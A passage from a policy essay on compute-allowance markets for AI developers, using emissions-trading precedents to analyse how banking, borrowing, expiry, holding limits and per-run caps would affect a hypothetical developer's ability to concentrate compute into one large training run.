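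As a rough comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the example market's speed and utilisation, that is 1.2×10^26 to 5.7×10^26 operations. A's burst would use at least five times as many chips for two or three times as long.

Developers don't usually put most of their compute into one model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the cost of training their released models. The final training runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. The final runs' share of computing operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because chips are idle more often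 during experiments.

If the cap covered experiments as well as final runs, and A followed OpenAI's pattern, A's final runs would normally use only about 2×10^26 of its 2×10^27 operations. A could make one final run several times larger, without any banking or trading, by cutting back on experiments that year. It would still need some experiments to learn which methods will work in a large run, but it could do most of them the year before.

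More compute doesn't always produce a more capable model, either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. The reason was a shift in the balance between pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and post-training, which then improves it. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods for reasoning then let them get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

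OpenAI could have used the same methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors were catching up. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch's Josh You, who believes OpenAI was alarmed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. If GPT-5 had followed the earlier trend, its pre-training alone would have needed about 10^27 operations.

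A developer with a large stock of banked allowances might sensibly spend it on many medium-sized runs, and one of those could produce a more dangerous model than any earlier, larger run. This possibility weakens the case for treating the size of a run as a measure of its danger. A regulator that worried only about sudden large runs would miss such a model.

Large runs may still matter, however. Including experiments, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch also expected the savings to be temporary, because developers were increasing post-training compute so fast that it would soon rival pre-training compute. Further gains would then need bigger runs again. Public data can't yet confirm this for GPT-6, since the largest run Epoch knows of is still Grok 4's.

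Under a cap on all computing, A could also use its banked allowances for research done by AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a company with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, whose AI systems take over more and more of the research. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations, and the largest source of uncertainty in the outcome is how fast efficiency improves. In the model, the amount of compute a company has doesn't affect whether the acceleration sustains itself, so a burst of extra compute wouldn't make it self-sustaining. But A could run 2.5 times as many automated researchers for a year, and progress would probably be faster during that year.

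### Whether A would have the chips

The best reason to doubt that a burst would happen is limited hardware. A's 500,000 chips can perform only 6.3×10^27 operations in a year, however many allowances A has saved.

A probably wouldn't want to train one model for a whole year anyway. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but that runs of more than about nine months waste compute, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose that A must finish by a fixed date and can't change its chips or methods once the run has started. Chips give 1.35 times as much computing for the money each year and methods become three times as efficient, which together makes a factor of 4.05. The effective compute of a run that lasts D years is then proportional to:

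D × 4.05^(−D)

This is largest when D = 1/ln 4.05, which is about 0.71 years or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's central estimate. In that time A's chips perform about 4.5×10^27 operations, slightly less than the burst requires. If methods improve sixfold a year, the best length drops to under six months and the run shrinks to about 3×10^27 operations. Unless A gets more chips, it has little reason to save much more than it does in the example.

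The utilisation of 40% is also generous. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training on a chip similar to the H100, and at most 20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. At 20%, A's burst would take more than a year and a half.

Some real companies, however, already have enough chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using chips equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development, including training. At 40% utilisation, it could complete A's burst in 83 days with all its chips, or in 166 days with the half it used for research and development. Final runs usually get roughly a tenth of research and development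 compute, and with that share OpenAI would need four and a half years. Such a burst is possible, but it would disrupt most of a company's other work.

Cost wouldn't prevent the burst. It takes about 3.5 billion chip-hours, which would cost $5 billion to $10 billion at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch assumes for an H100. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

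How well the hardware limit holds depends on what the cap covers. If it covers all computing, a developer with allowances for 2×10^27 operations a year can keep only about 160,000 chips busy, and once developers have adjusted to the cap, few will want to own many more. A developer with 160,000 chips can't perform more than 2×10^27 operations in a year, however many allowances it has banked. If all four developers are in the same position, banking can't raise their combined total above 8×10^27 a year. The limit is weakest when the cap is new, because developers still have the chips they bought before it. A developer planning a burst could also weaken the limit by buying spare chips.

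If the cap covered only training, as Christoph proposes, hardware would soon stop being much of an obstacle, because developers could keep buying chips to serve their customers and later use them to train. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If A's fleet only doubled each year while A was saving allowances, it would have 4 million chips by the fourth year and could finish the burst in 36 days.

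A can also rent chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. If A rented that much compute, it could finish the burst in 181 days instead of 290. Even if the allowance rules covered rented chips, A would comply with them because it has the allowances.

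The run could be split between sites, as developers have done before. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so the company had to train it across several, according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*. The New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s, about half of what a 100-day burst needs. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

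Better methods also weaken the hardware limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if methods improve about threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, a model that takes 1.45 million chips today would take about 160,000 in two years.

### What the registry would show

A would have to save for three years, and the regulator's register would record every allowance it kept, so the regulator could work out the largest run A's bank would cover. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests two other sources of information, an international register of AI chips and compulsory reports from developers and cloud providers on the compute they use for training. With all three, a regulator could see both A's allowances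 and the chips it might use them on.

A regulator can't tell from the size of a developer's bank of allowances what the developer plans to do with it. The power companies in the Acid Rain Program had a large bank and used it gradually. Most developers would probably save allowances for ordinary reasons too, such as a delayed project or an expected rise in price. If the regulator investigated every large bank, it would mostly find nothing wrong, and it might miss the one developer that was preparing a sudden large training run.

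The regulator can also learn of the run from the register too late. Developers surrender allowances after the compliance period ends, so A could train the model first and buy the allowances from other companies afterwards. A could reduce its risk by signing contracts in advance for the right to buy them at an agreed price. Unless the regulator required companies to report such contracts, it would see only several medium-sized banks. Frequent reports on how developers were using their chips would reveal the run while it was still going on.

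Even then, the regulator needs the power to stop the run. If developers can use banked allowances in the same way as new ones, A is doing nothing illegal and the regulator cannot intervene. It would need a rule, written before A began saving, that limits how developers can use banked allowances or how large a single run can be.

A developer might pay the penalty for computing without allowances instead of buying them. Suppose the penalty is $5 million per 10^24 operations, two and a half times the price of an allowance. The developer could then exceed its allocation by 3×10^27 operations for $15 billion. If it expected the model to be worth more than that, and the law imposed no harsher penalty, a ban on banking wouldn't stop it.

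## Rules that limit how banked allowances can be used

Developer A covers its burst of 5×10^27 operations with this year's allowances (2×10^27) and three years' savings (3×10^27). Emissions regulators have found several ways to shrink banked allowances or make them less useful. A compute regulator could copy these methods or limit the size or speed of the run itself, as several proposals for international AI agreements would.

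### Expiry

Some allowances lapse if their owners don't use them in time. In the United States, this applies to allowances for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. A law of December 2020 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reduce HFC production and consumption to 15% of earlier levels by 2036. According to EPA's *HFC Allowances*, which lists the allocations for 2027, each allowance is valid from 1 January to 31 December of its year. EPA (2023) explained in its notice for the 2024 allowances that companies may transfer them but can use them only for that year's production and imports. The regulation, as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Prohibitions relating to regulated substances*, also prohibits transferring an allowance after 31 December of its year.

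Under this rule, A would have no savings, and its own allowances would cover a run of 2×10^27 operations. If allowances stayed valid for one extra year, A could add the 10^27 it saved in the third year and reach 3×10^27. It could reach 4×10^27 by saving all of its third-year allocation, but then it would train nothing that year.

Even strict expiry doesn't stop A from training one model from September to April on two years' allowances, which cover 4×10^27 operations.

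A company can also use an allowance before it expires to make something it can keep. A chemical company with HFC allowances left in December can make more gas and store it in tanks. A developer can use its last operations of the year on a model it hasn't finished training, then continue in January. In three years A could put 6×10^27 operations into the same model this way. It probably wouldn't want to, because the early operations would use old methods and the later ones would have to build on an outdated design.

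### Limits on carrying allowances over

Fisheries regulators often let a quota holder carry over a small share of an unused quota, commonly about 10%, as in Alaska's halibut fishery. With a 10% limit on banked compute allowances, A could bank 2×10^26 operations from the year before and do a run of 2.2×10^27. Unused allowances from earlier years wouldn't accumulate.

South Korea's carbon market limits how many allowances a company can bank based on how many it sells. The rules appear in *Korea Emissions Trading System (K-ETS)*, a profile by the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum for governments with carbon markets. For 2026, a company with a surplus can bank up to six times its net sales, meaning the allowances it sold minus those it bought. The multiple rises by one each year and reaches ten in 2030. Companies that are short of allowances are exempt from the net-sales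 condition.

A would therefore have to sell one in every seven of its spare allowances to keep the other six. If the limit covers its whole bank each year, the savings grow like this (one allowance covers 10^24 operations):

| Year | Spare allowances, including savings | Sold | Banked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 143 | 857 |
| 2 | 1,857 | 265 | 1,592 |
| 3 | 2,592 | 370 | 2,222 |

A could then do a run of about 4.2×10^27 operations. If the limit equalled net sales, A would have to sell half of its spare allowances each year, and the run would shrink to 2.9×10^27.

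China let companies bank allowances without limit at first but has restricted banking since 2024. According to ICAP's *Compare ETS*, power companies can bank 10,000 tonnes' worth of allowances plus 1.5 times their net sales from 2019 to 2024. For steel, cement and aluminium companies, the fixed amount is 100,000 tonnes. If A faced the same multiple, without the fixed amount, after three years of saving, it would have to sell 1,200 of its 3,000 spare allowances to keep the other 1,800. It could then do a run of 3.8×10^27.

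These rules do more to get unused allowances onto the market than to limit any one company's use. After the year ends, developer A could buy allowances to replace those it sold, and it wouldn't need permission to bank them because it would use them straight away. The rules also depend on somebody wanting to buy, and if all four developers are trying to save, they can't all be net sellers.

### Limits on holding them

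California limits how many allowances a participant can own at once. CARB's *Facts About Holding Limit for Linked Cap-and-Trade Programs* (2024), from the California Air Resources Board, gives this formula, in millions of allowances:

holding limit = 0.1 × 25 + 0.025 × (annual budget − 25)

California and Québec share a budget of 303.08 million allowances for 2026, so the limit is 9.452 million, or about 3.1% of the budget. A company shares this limit with its direct corporate associates. Allowances from the current year and all earlier years count towards the same limit, so it covers banked allowances too. Each future vintage has a separate limit. CARB's *Amendments to the Regulation for the California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* changed both the section that contains the formula and the section on annual budgets, so the fact sheet's limits for later years may be out of date.

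The same percentage wouldn't work in the example market, because 3.1% of the cap is only 2.5×10^26 operations, an eighth of what each developer receives in a year. A market with four large participants needs a limit based on each one's allocation. ICAP reports that the exchange that handles trading in China's carbon market lets a company with emissions to cover hold up to its annual allocation plus allowances for 1 million tonnes. If A could hold its allocation plus 10%, it would never own allowances for more than 2.2×10^27 operations at once.

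The holding limit also limits A's run if A surrenders its allowances once, after the year ends, because it must then have them all in its account together. If A surrenders them every month, it can keep refilling the account and use more over the year than it may hold at once. California also exempts from its holding limit some of the allowances that companies set aside to cover their own emissions. A compute regulator that copied this exemption would exempt the allowances A needs for its run.

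### Two allowances for one

The closest precedent for the burst problem comes from a cap-and-trade programme for nitrogen oxides that a group of north-eastern US states began in 1999. Nitrogen oxides from power stations help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, which is worst on hot summer days, so the programme covered emissions from May to September. The states worried that companies would save allowances for years and then use them all in one hot summer, when both electricity demand and ozone levels were high.

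The states' answer was progressive flow control. EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) sets out the rule and what happened under it. After each season, EPA counted all the banked allowances. If the total was more than 10% of the season's budget, it calculated this ratio for the following season:

r = (0.1 × budget) / total bank

Each company could use the fraction r of its banked allowances at one allowance per ton. If it used any of the rest, it had to surrender two per ton. In EPA's example, the budget is 300,000 allowances and the bank is 35,000, so r is 0.86. A company with 1,000 banked allowances can use 860 of them at one per ton. The other 140 cover only 70 tons, so the 1,000 allowances cover 930 tons in total.

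If all four developers in the example market have saved equally, the bank contains 12×10^27 operations' worth of allowances. Ten per cent of the annual cap is 0.8×10^27, so r is 0.8/12, or about 0.067. A can use 0.2×10^27 of its savings normally, and the remaining 2.8×10^27 cover only half as many operations:

2 + 0.2 + 2.8/2 = 3.6 (×10^27 operations)

If A were the only developer saving, r would rise to 0.27 and A's run to 3.9×10^27. The rule is therefore more lenient towards a lone saver, the case a compute regulator might worry about most. A ratio based on each company's own bank would prevent this, and EPA considered one in 1997 while designing a larger programme. If each developer could use savings worth 10% of its own annual allocation at full value, A's run would be 3.6×10^27 whatever its competitors did. But under a two-for-one rule, savings always keep at least half their value,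 so A could offset the penalty by saving for longer.

A could also avoid the penalty entirely by trading. Suppose that in the fourth year its three competitors again use only half their new allowances and plan to save the other 3,000. They don't much mind which year's allowances they save, so A can swap its 3,000 old allowances for their new ones and pay the difference in price. It then has 5,000 new allowances and can use all of them without penalty.

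In that year, A performs 5×10^27 operations and its competitors together perform 3×10^27, which adds up to exactly the annual cap. Flow control limits the total for a season, but it does not prevent one participant from using most of it.

### Whether flow control changed behaviour

Flow control applied in every season from 2000 to 2002, and companies kept banking allowances. The bank more than doubled, from 43,585 allowances after the 1999 season to 94,163 after the 2002 season, or over 40% of a season's budget. The share of banked allowances that companies could use normally fell from 50% in 2000 to 27% in 2002.

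Emissions stayed below the budget every season, as the states had hoped. But companies as a group never needed more than the new allowances, so the years from 2000 to 2002 provide little evidence of how well the rule would have restrained them if they had needed banked ones too. EPA concluded that the rule had little effect on emissions or the market, and that too much else was changing to show that it had influenced companies' decisions. Buyers did take the rule into account, and paid about $150 to $250 less for banked allowances than for new ones.

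Despite the surplus, companies surrendered 26,505 allowances at the two-for-one rate. About 90% of these would soon have become worthless anyway, because the states were moving to EPA's larger programme and retiring all the old allowances at the end of 2002. Most states gave companies replacements in proportion to their banked allowances, but excluded those from 1999. Pennsylvania also excluded those from 2000, and Maryland ignored banked allowances altogether. Companies therefore had reason to use the excluded allowances, even at half value, and keep newer ones that would earn replacements. They left only 566 allowances from 1999 unused.

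EPA attributes many of the other two-for-one surrenders, about 2,600 allowances, to convenience. Half of the transactions involved six allowances or fewer, too few to be worth trading for. Factories accounted for nearly 6% of emissions but about 25% of these 2,600 allowances, perhaps because they had less trading experience than the power companies. A similar lack of experience would matter to a university or a start-up, though it might matter less among a few large AI developers.

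Critics of flow control pointed out that ozone can reach harmful levels within hours, whereas the rule applied to a whole summer's emissions. A power station could still run at full capacity on the hottest day. EPA accepted that the rule did not directly limit daily emissions and suggested separate controls on particular plants where those emissions were a problem. A compute regulator has much the same problem when it uses an annual rule to prevent a single run.

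EPA kept flow control in the larger programme, which began in 2003. It moved that programme's banked allowances to a successor on 1 January 2009, according to EPA's *The NOx Budget Trading Program*.

For comparison, this table shows the largest run A could do within the fourth year under each rule if it bought no allowances:

| Rule | Largest run (×10^27 operations) |
|---|---|
| Unlimited banking | 5 |
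| Korean limit for 2026, six times net sales | 4.2 |
| Chinese multiple, 1.5 times net sales | 3.8 |
| Progressive flow control, all four developers saving | 3.6 |
| One extra year of validity | 3 |
| 10% carry-over | 2.2 |
| Expiry at the end of the year | 2 |

None of these rules stops the burst if A can buy enough allowances from its competitors. Strict banking rules therefore work best together with a limit on how many allowances one developer can hold or use.

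### Limits on the run itself

A per-run limit applies to all allowances, whether banked or bought, so a firm can't get around it by buying more. If the limit is 10^27 operations, A can use its 5×10^27 operations of allowances to train five separate models at the limit, but can't use them all on one model.

Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a limit of this size, about twice the largest training run known to Epoch AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that only four specify thresholds. Their bans on training start at 10^24, 10^25 or, in two cases, 10^27 operations. Miotti wrote one of the two 10^27 proposals and also worked with Wasil on a treaty draft with a much lower starting limit of 10^24.

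The lowest limits would rule out ordinary work in the example market. At 2×10^20 operations a second, A would reach a limit of 10^24 in under an hour and a half. A limit that low fits a policy of stopping advanced AI development, and it would make little sense to combine it with a market that issues each developer 2×10^27 operations a year. With a limit of 10^27, A could train for 58 days.

Aguirre would also limit speed to 10^20 operations a second, and Miotti would limit it to 10^19. Aguirre's speed limit applies to inference, so it restricts how fast a finished AI system can run. Because a system can run indefinitely, its speed is easier to limit than its total computation. *Keep the Future Human* presents limits on total computation and speed together as a way to prevent runaway superintelligence.

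A regulator could apply a similar speed limit to training. At 10^20 operations a second, the burst would take 19 months instead of 290 days, and at 10^19 it would take about 16 years. Inspectors would have more time to notice the run and intervene. Developers would also have less reason to attempt it, since training methods would improve a great deal before it finished. But a speed limit alone doesn't cap total operations, and at 10^20 operations a second a developer can still perform 3.2×10^27 in a year.

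Better methods weaken both limits. If methods become three times as efficient every year, the regulator would have to lower a limit of 10^27 operations to about 3.7×10^25 by the fourth year to hold effective compute constant. Under Miotti and Wasil's draft, governments would review the limit at least once a year to account for such improvements. Each reduction would hurt developers that had bought chips for larger runs, and they would presumably oppose it.

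### What the regulator would have to measure

To enforce a per-run limit, the regulator has to decide which operations count towards a model's total. Under the detailed rules in *Keep the Future Human*, if a developer trains an existing model further, the total includes the original training, the additional training and the preparation of the new data. If a large model produces training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total includes the training of both. So A couldn't get round the limit by pausing a run in December and continuing it in January. It also couldn't do so by spending 8×10^26 operations on a large model and 3×10^26 on a smaller one that learns from it, because the smaller model would count as 1.1×10^27.

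The rules don't count trial models that people examine and discard, so A could train ten models with 5×10^26 operations each, keep the best and stay within the limit, even though the search used 5×10^27 operations in total. Counting every trial would close this gap but would also count ordinary research toward some later model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bans new training above 10^24 operations and sets a separate limit of 10^23 for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of these models are already public, so nobody can stop people from using them, but the agreement could still prevent large modifications. Monitoring would begin at 10^22 operations, which is about a week of computing on 16 H100s.

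*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examines how to measure training compute for the EU's AI Act. It recommends counting all computing that directly contributes to changes in a released model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), with specific exceptions. The total can be estimated either from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, or from the model's size and the amount of training data. The second method usually assumes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, so a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 1.7×10^14 tokens would need about 10^27 operations. If the chip records showed 3×10^27, the regulator would have good reason to ask what the other 2×10^27 were used for.

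A per-run limit depends on distinguishing one model from another. Erben and colleagues warn that this is getting harder because developers increasingly train models on data from other models, and they update released models so often that it is difficult to say when one becomes a new model.

Chips could do some of the counting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes hardware that records operations and halts a run before it exceeds its authorised total. The count has to cover every chip and site used in the run, because a developer could get around a per-chip limit by splitting the run among more chips. A's burst, for example, needs 10^22 operations from each of 500,000 chips, but only 5×10^21 from each of a million.

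A speed limit needs less information about the model. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and check how they are connected, without knowing what they are computing. The regulator would have to specify whether the limit applied to the chips' rated speed or the speed they reach in practice. A limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on rated speed allows about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would take four years to finish the burst. Developers could get around a limit on each data centre by splitting the work between sites, so here too the regulator would need to know which sites were working together.

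### The rush before the deadline

The main drawback of a tight limit on saving is that it encourages companies to use allowances before they lapse. In June, A has no reason to perform 10^24 operations that would earn it less than the $2 million it could get for the allowance. In late December, if nobody wants to buy the allowance and A has idle chips, its only remaining cost is running them. The work takes about 690,000 chip-hours. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs $80 a megawatt-hour, the power costs about $80,000. A would then do any computing worth more than that.

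Evidence from emissions markets only weakly supports the idea that a deadline makes companies do more of the capped activity. Power companies in the north-east hurried to surrender allowances that were about to lapse, but they used them in place of newer ones, and total emissions stayed below the budget. Testing whether a deadline increases the capped activity would require a market in which companies had few newer allowances to save.

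Korea's experience shows that a tight carry-over limit can also make prices unstable. The government reduced its limit from twice net sales in 2021 and 2022 to one times net sales for 2023. In September 2023, with permit prices falling, it planned to raise the limit to three times net sales, according to Argus Media's *South Korea to review emissions market regulations* (2023). The finance ministry blamed existing regulations for unstable prices and an imbalance between supply and demand. A tight limit can have this effect because companies must sell their surplus allowances before the deadline, although a generous supply of allowances probably contributed too. In December 2024, after companies pressed for a further change, the environment ministry agreed to five times net sales, as Asia Business Daily reported. The limit planned for 2030 is ten times net sales. AI developers would have at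 least as much influence as Korean steelmakers, so a compute regulator should expect similar pressure to loosen its limits.

Cheap leftover allowances could even help a developer that trains first and buys allowances after the year ends. If A's competitors each had a quarter of their allowances left, A could buy another 1.5×10^27 operations on top of its own 2×10^27, perhaps at a very low price. With unlimited banking, the competitors would have kept those allowances or charged more for them.

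Letting developers carry over a small share of their allowances removes much of the year-end rush to use or sell them. If the limit is 10% and that comes to 200 allowances, a developer with 200 left in December can keep them all, and one with 500 needs to use or sell only 300. The regulator could also make half the allowances expire in June, so that fewer lapse at once. Southern California's RECLAIM market staggers the expiry dates of its permits in a similar way.

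Gradual shrinkage avoids a single deadline altogether. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a saved allowance could lose two thirds of its value each year, or about 9% a month, and its effective compute would stay the same. By the fourth year, A's savings would cover this many operations:

(1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27) × 10^27 ≈ 0.5×10^27

Its run would be about 2.5×10^27, half the original burst. A would still have some reason to use allowances early, but that reason would be no stronger in December than in any other month.

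Shrinkage and expiry both penalise a developer that delays a run for safety tests. Suppose A postpones a run of 10^27 operations from November to February. With a 10% carry-over, it can keep only 200 of the 1,000 allowances it had set aside. The regulator could let it keep the other 800 for that run alone, provided A had registered the run's size before the delay. This would remove the penalty for testing without letting A save the extra allowances for a larger run.

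A regulator concerned only with very large training runs could instead limit the compute used in each run and allow unlimited banking. Allowances would never expire, so developers would have no reason to rush to use them. But a developer could still use all its banked allowances in one year on many smaller models or on automated research, so a government trying to slow AI development would still need to restrict the banked allowances themselves.

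## Borrowing against future allowances

Developer A had to save for three years to collect the allowances for its burst. If the regulator permitted borrowing, A could use allowances from future years and start training this year. It would repay the loan by doing less computing later, so its total computing would stay the same.

Economists defend borrowing because it lowers the cost of a temporary shortage of allowances. Suppose the power stations from the banking example, which would emit 100 tons a year without regulation, face the two caps in the opposite order, with 38 allowances this year and 80 next year. Without borrowing, they must cut emissions by 62 tons this year and 20 next year. If they can borrow 22 of next year's allowances, they cut 40 tons and then 42. They emit 118 tons over the two years either way, but borrowing lowers the cost in today's money from about $2,110 to $1,640.

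Fankhauser and Hepburn (2009), in *Carbon markets in space and time*, explain that a firm might want to delay emissions cuts until old equipment needs replacing, a bad year for business has passed, or a technology it expects soon is available. They also warn that without borrowing, even a slight shortage of allowances at the end of a period can drive the price up to the penalty plus the next period's expected price, if firms have no quick way to cut emissions. AI developers would have shortages too. If a hardware fault in late December means a run needs 10^26 more operations than planned, a loan of a few weeks would let the developer finish it.

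The developer could also borrow from a competitor with spare allowances. Unlike borrowing from future vintages, a loan between firms doesn't raise the total number of allowances available this year, so Fankhauser and Hepburn don't regard it as a threat to a scheme.

A long compliance period has the same effect as borrowing. If a compute regulator set a three-year period to save paperwork, A could use all three years' allowances, 6×10^27 operations, in the first year.

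### How much a borrower should repay

Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that firms free to move emissions between years often cause too much damage early and too little later. Suppose the cap for the power stations is 60 tons a year for twenty years, the interest rate is 5%, and firms repay one allowance for each one they borrow. They then avoid only 24 tons in the first year and 61 in the last, so their emissions start at 76 tons and end at 39.

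Their remedy of letting saved allowances grow also works for loans, so a firm that borrows 100 allowances repays 105 a year later. Under this rule, the firms in the example emit 60 tons every year.

The right ratio depends on how the allowance price should change over time. A firm that borrows one allowance saves today's price, p. If the price rises at a yearly rate g, repaying R allowances next year costs R × p × (1 + g), which the firm discounts at the interest rate r. It gains nothing from borrowing when:

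R = (1 + r) / (1 + g)

Akao and Managi derive the continuous version of this rule in *A Tradable Permit System in an Intertemporal Economy* (2007). If only total pollution over time matters, the price should rise at the interest rate, so R is 1 and borrowers owe no extra allowances. Otherwise, the regulator has to know the right price for every future year, which Akao and Managi consider a heavy burden. A compute regulator might not even know whether the price should rise or fall, because better methods make each later operation more powerful while safety research could make it less dangerous.

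### Why regulators restrict borrowing

Fankhauser and Hepburn doubt that governments are well equipped to judge whether a company that borrows allowances can repay them. The least solvent companies are also likely to want the largest loans. If one of them fails before repaying, nobody makes the cut that was supposed to balance its extra emissions. An AI developer that bet everything on one large training run and got a disappointing model could run out of money and allowances at the same time.

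The damage from a failure depends partly on how the regulator issues allowances. If A would have received free allowances in later years, the regulator can cancel those, which covers most of the debt. If A had to buy its allowances at auction, the regulator has no allocation to cancel and can make up the difference only by selling fewer allowances to everyone else.

Debtors also have a reason to lobby for a looser cap. If A owes 5,200 allowances and each is worth $2 million, its debt is $10.4 billion. Loosening the cap enough to halve the price would save A $5.2 billion, and repealing it would save the full amount. Even a company that only expects the government to loosen or repeal the cap has a reason to borrow now and delay its cuts.

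A regulator could weaken this incentive by fixing the debt in money. Akao and Managi analyse a bank that takes in and gives out allowances but records each balance in money, at the market price, and adds interest at the market rate. If A borrowed 4,000 allowances on these terms at $2 million each and 10% interest, it would owe $8.8 billion after a year. It would have to hand in 4,400 allowances if the price stayed the same and 8,800 if the price halved, so a lower price would no longer shrink its debt. But the amount of computing A gave up would then depend on the price. Akao and Managi find that such a bank can produce undesirable outcomes as well as the efficient one, so the regulator can't be sure of getting the efficient one.

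Loans also need a final repayment date. Without one, a developer could keep repaying old loans with new ones. If A owed 4×10^27 operations at 30% interest a year, the interest would take 1.2×10^27 a year, or 60% of its allocation, but A would never have to repay the 4×10^27 itself.

Borrowing also makes it harder for a regulator to act on new information. Akao and Managi argue that the regulator sometimes needs to devalue existing allowances as it learns more about the harm from pollution. It can devalue allowances that a firm has saved, but not those that the firm has already borrowed and used.

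### What existing schemes allow

Firms in the EU's carbon market have been able to borrow from the next year's allowances because they receive them before they must surrender allowances for the current year. In 2009, as Fankhauser and Hepburn describe, firms received each year's allowances in February and surrendered allowances for the previous year on 30 April. A firm that was short for 2008 could therefore use its 2009 allowances without paying interest. The EU has since moved these dates to 30 June and 30 September, so firms can still borrow from their free allowances in this way. They can borrow less as governments auction more allowances and give away fewer.

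A firm can renew this kind of loan every year. If A used 4×10^27 operations in 2030, it could surrender its allowances for 2030 and 2031, then cover its 2031 computing with its 2032 allowances, and so on. It would have to cut back only when the regulator stopped the borrowing, as the EU's rules in 2009 did at the end of each multi-year phase.

The Waxman-Markey bill, a failed American climate bill, expressly allowed borrowing. According to Fankhauser and Hepburn, the draft let firms borrow allowances from one year ahead without interest. Firms could also borrow from two to five years ahead, with interest, to cover up to 15% of their obligation (the allowances they had to surrender).

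South Korea permits borrowing only within a phase and sets percentage limits, which ICAP lists in its profile of the scheme. A company could borrow up to 20% of its obligation in the first phase, from 2015 to 2017, and 15% in 2018. The limit for 2026, the first year of the current phase, is 30%. A formula sets the limit for each of the next three years. For a company that must cover all its emissions, it amounts to:

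this year's limit = last year's limit − half the share borrowed last year

A company that borrows the full 30% in 2026 can therefore borrow at most 15% in 2027, 7.5% in 2028 and 3.75% in 2029. One that borrows nothing keeps its 30% limit. China has been stricter. It allowed borrowing only in 2021 and 2022, according to ICAP.

The Kyoto Protocol, which limited the emissions of richer countries from 2008 to 2012, had a repayment ratio. A country that exceeded its quota would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next quota for each tonne of excess (Godal and Klaassen 2003). If the country repaid five years later, the extra 0.3 tonnes would amount to interest of only about 5.4% a year. The penalty also applied only to countries that stayed in the agreement. Canada, whose emissions were well above its limit, gave notice in December 2011 that it would leave, and never had to make up the excess.

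Some schemes combine a fine with a forced loan, which Howison and Schwarz call withdrawal. For each tonne of emissions not covered by an allowance, the firm pays a fine and loses one of its next allowances. The EU has such a rule, and Chassagneux and colleagues put the fine at €100 a tonne since 2013, rising with inflation. Under withdrawal, a developer that exceeded its allocation by 3×10^27 operations and paid $15 billion in fines would also lose 3,000 later allowances, worth $6 billion at $2 million each.

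In the example market, these rules would let A do the following runs in the first year if it bought no allowances:

| Rule | Largest run (×10^27 operations) |
|---|---|
| Borrowing two full years | 6 |
| Waxman-Markey draft | 4.7 |
| EU calendar, with free allowances | 4 |
| Korean limit for 2026, 30% | 2.9 |
| Korean limit for 2018, 15% | 2.4 |
| No borrowing | 2 |

The 30% limit lets A increase its run by 43% because the limit is a share of the allowances A must surrender, so a larger run raises it. A compute regulator could avoid this by setting the limit as a share of A's allocation instead.

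### A training run on borrowed allowances

If A borrows two years' allowances, it can put 6×10^27 operations into one run, which would take its 500,000 chips about 347 days. The run would be larger than the burst after three years of saving, and the regulator would see no growing bank in the register beforehand. If A had to apply for the loan, the regulator would know in advance. Under the EU calendar A wouldn't have to apply, and the regulator might learn of the borrowing only after the year ended.

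With one-for-one repayment, A would have no allowances left from its next two allocations. At Kyoto's ratio of 1.3, it would owe 5.2×10^27 operations, but those allocations total only 4×10^27. It would have to buy the other 1.2×10^27 or give up 60% of its allocation for the fourth year. To ensure that A could repay from two years' allocations, the regulator would have to limit the loan to about 3.1×10^27.

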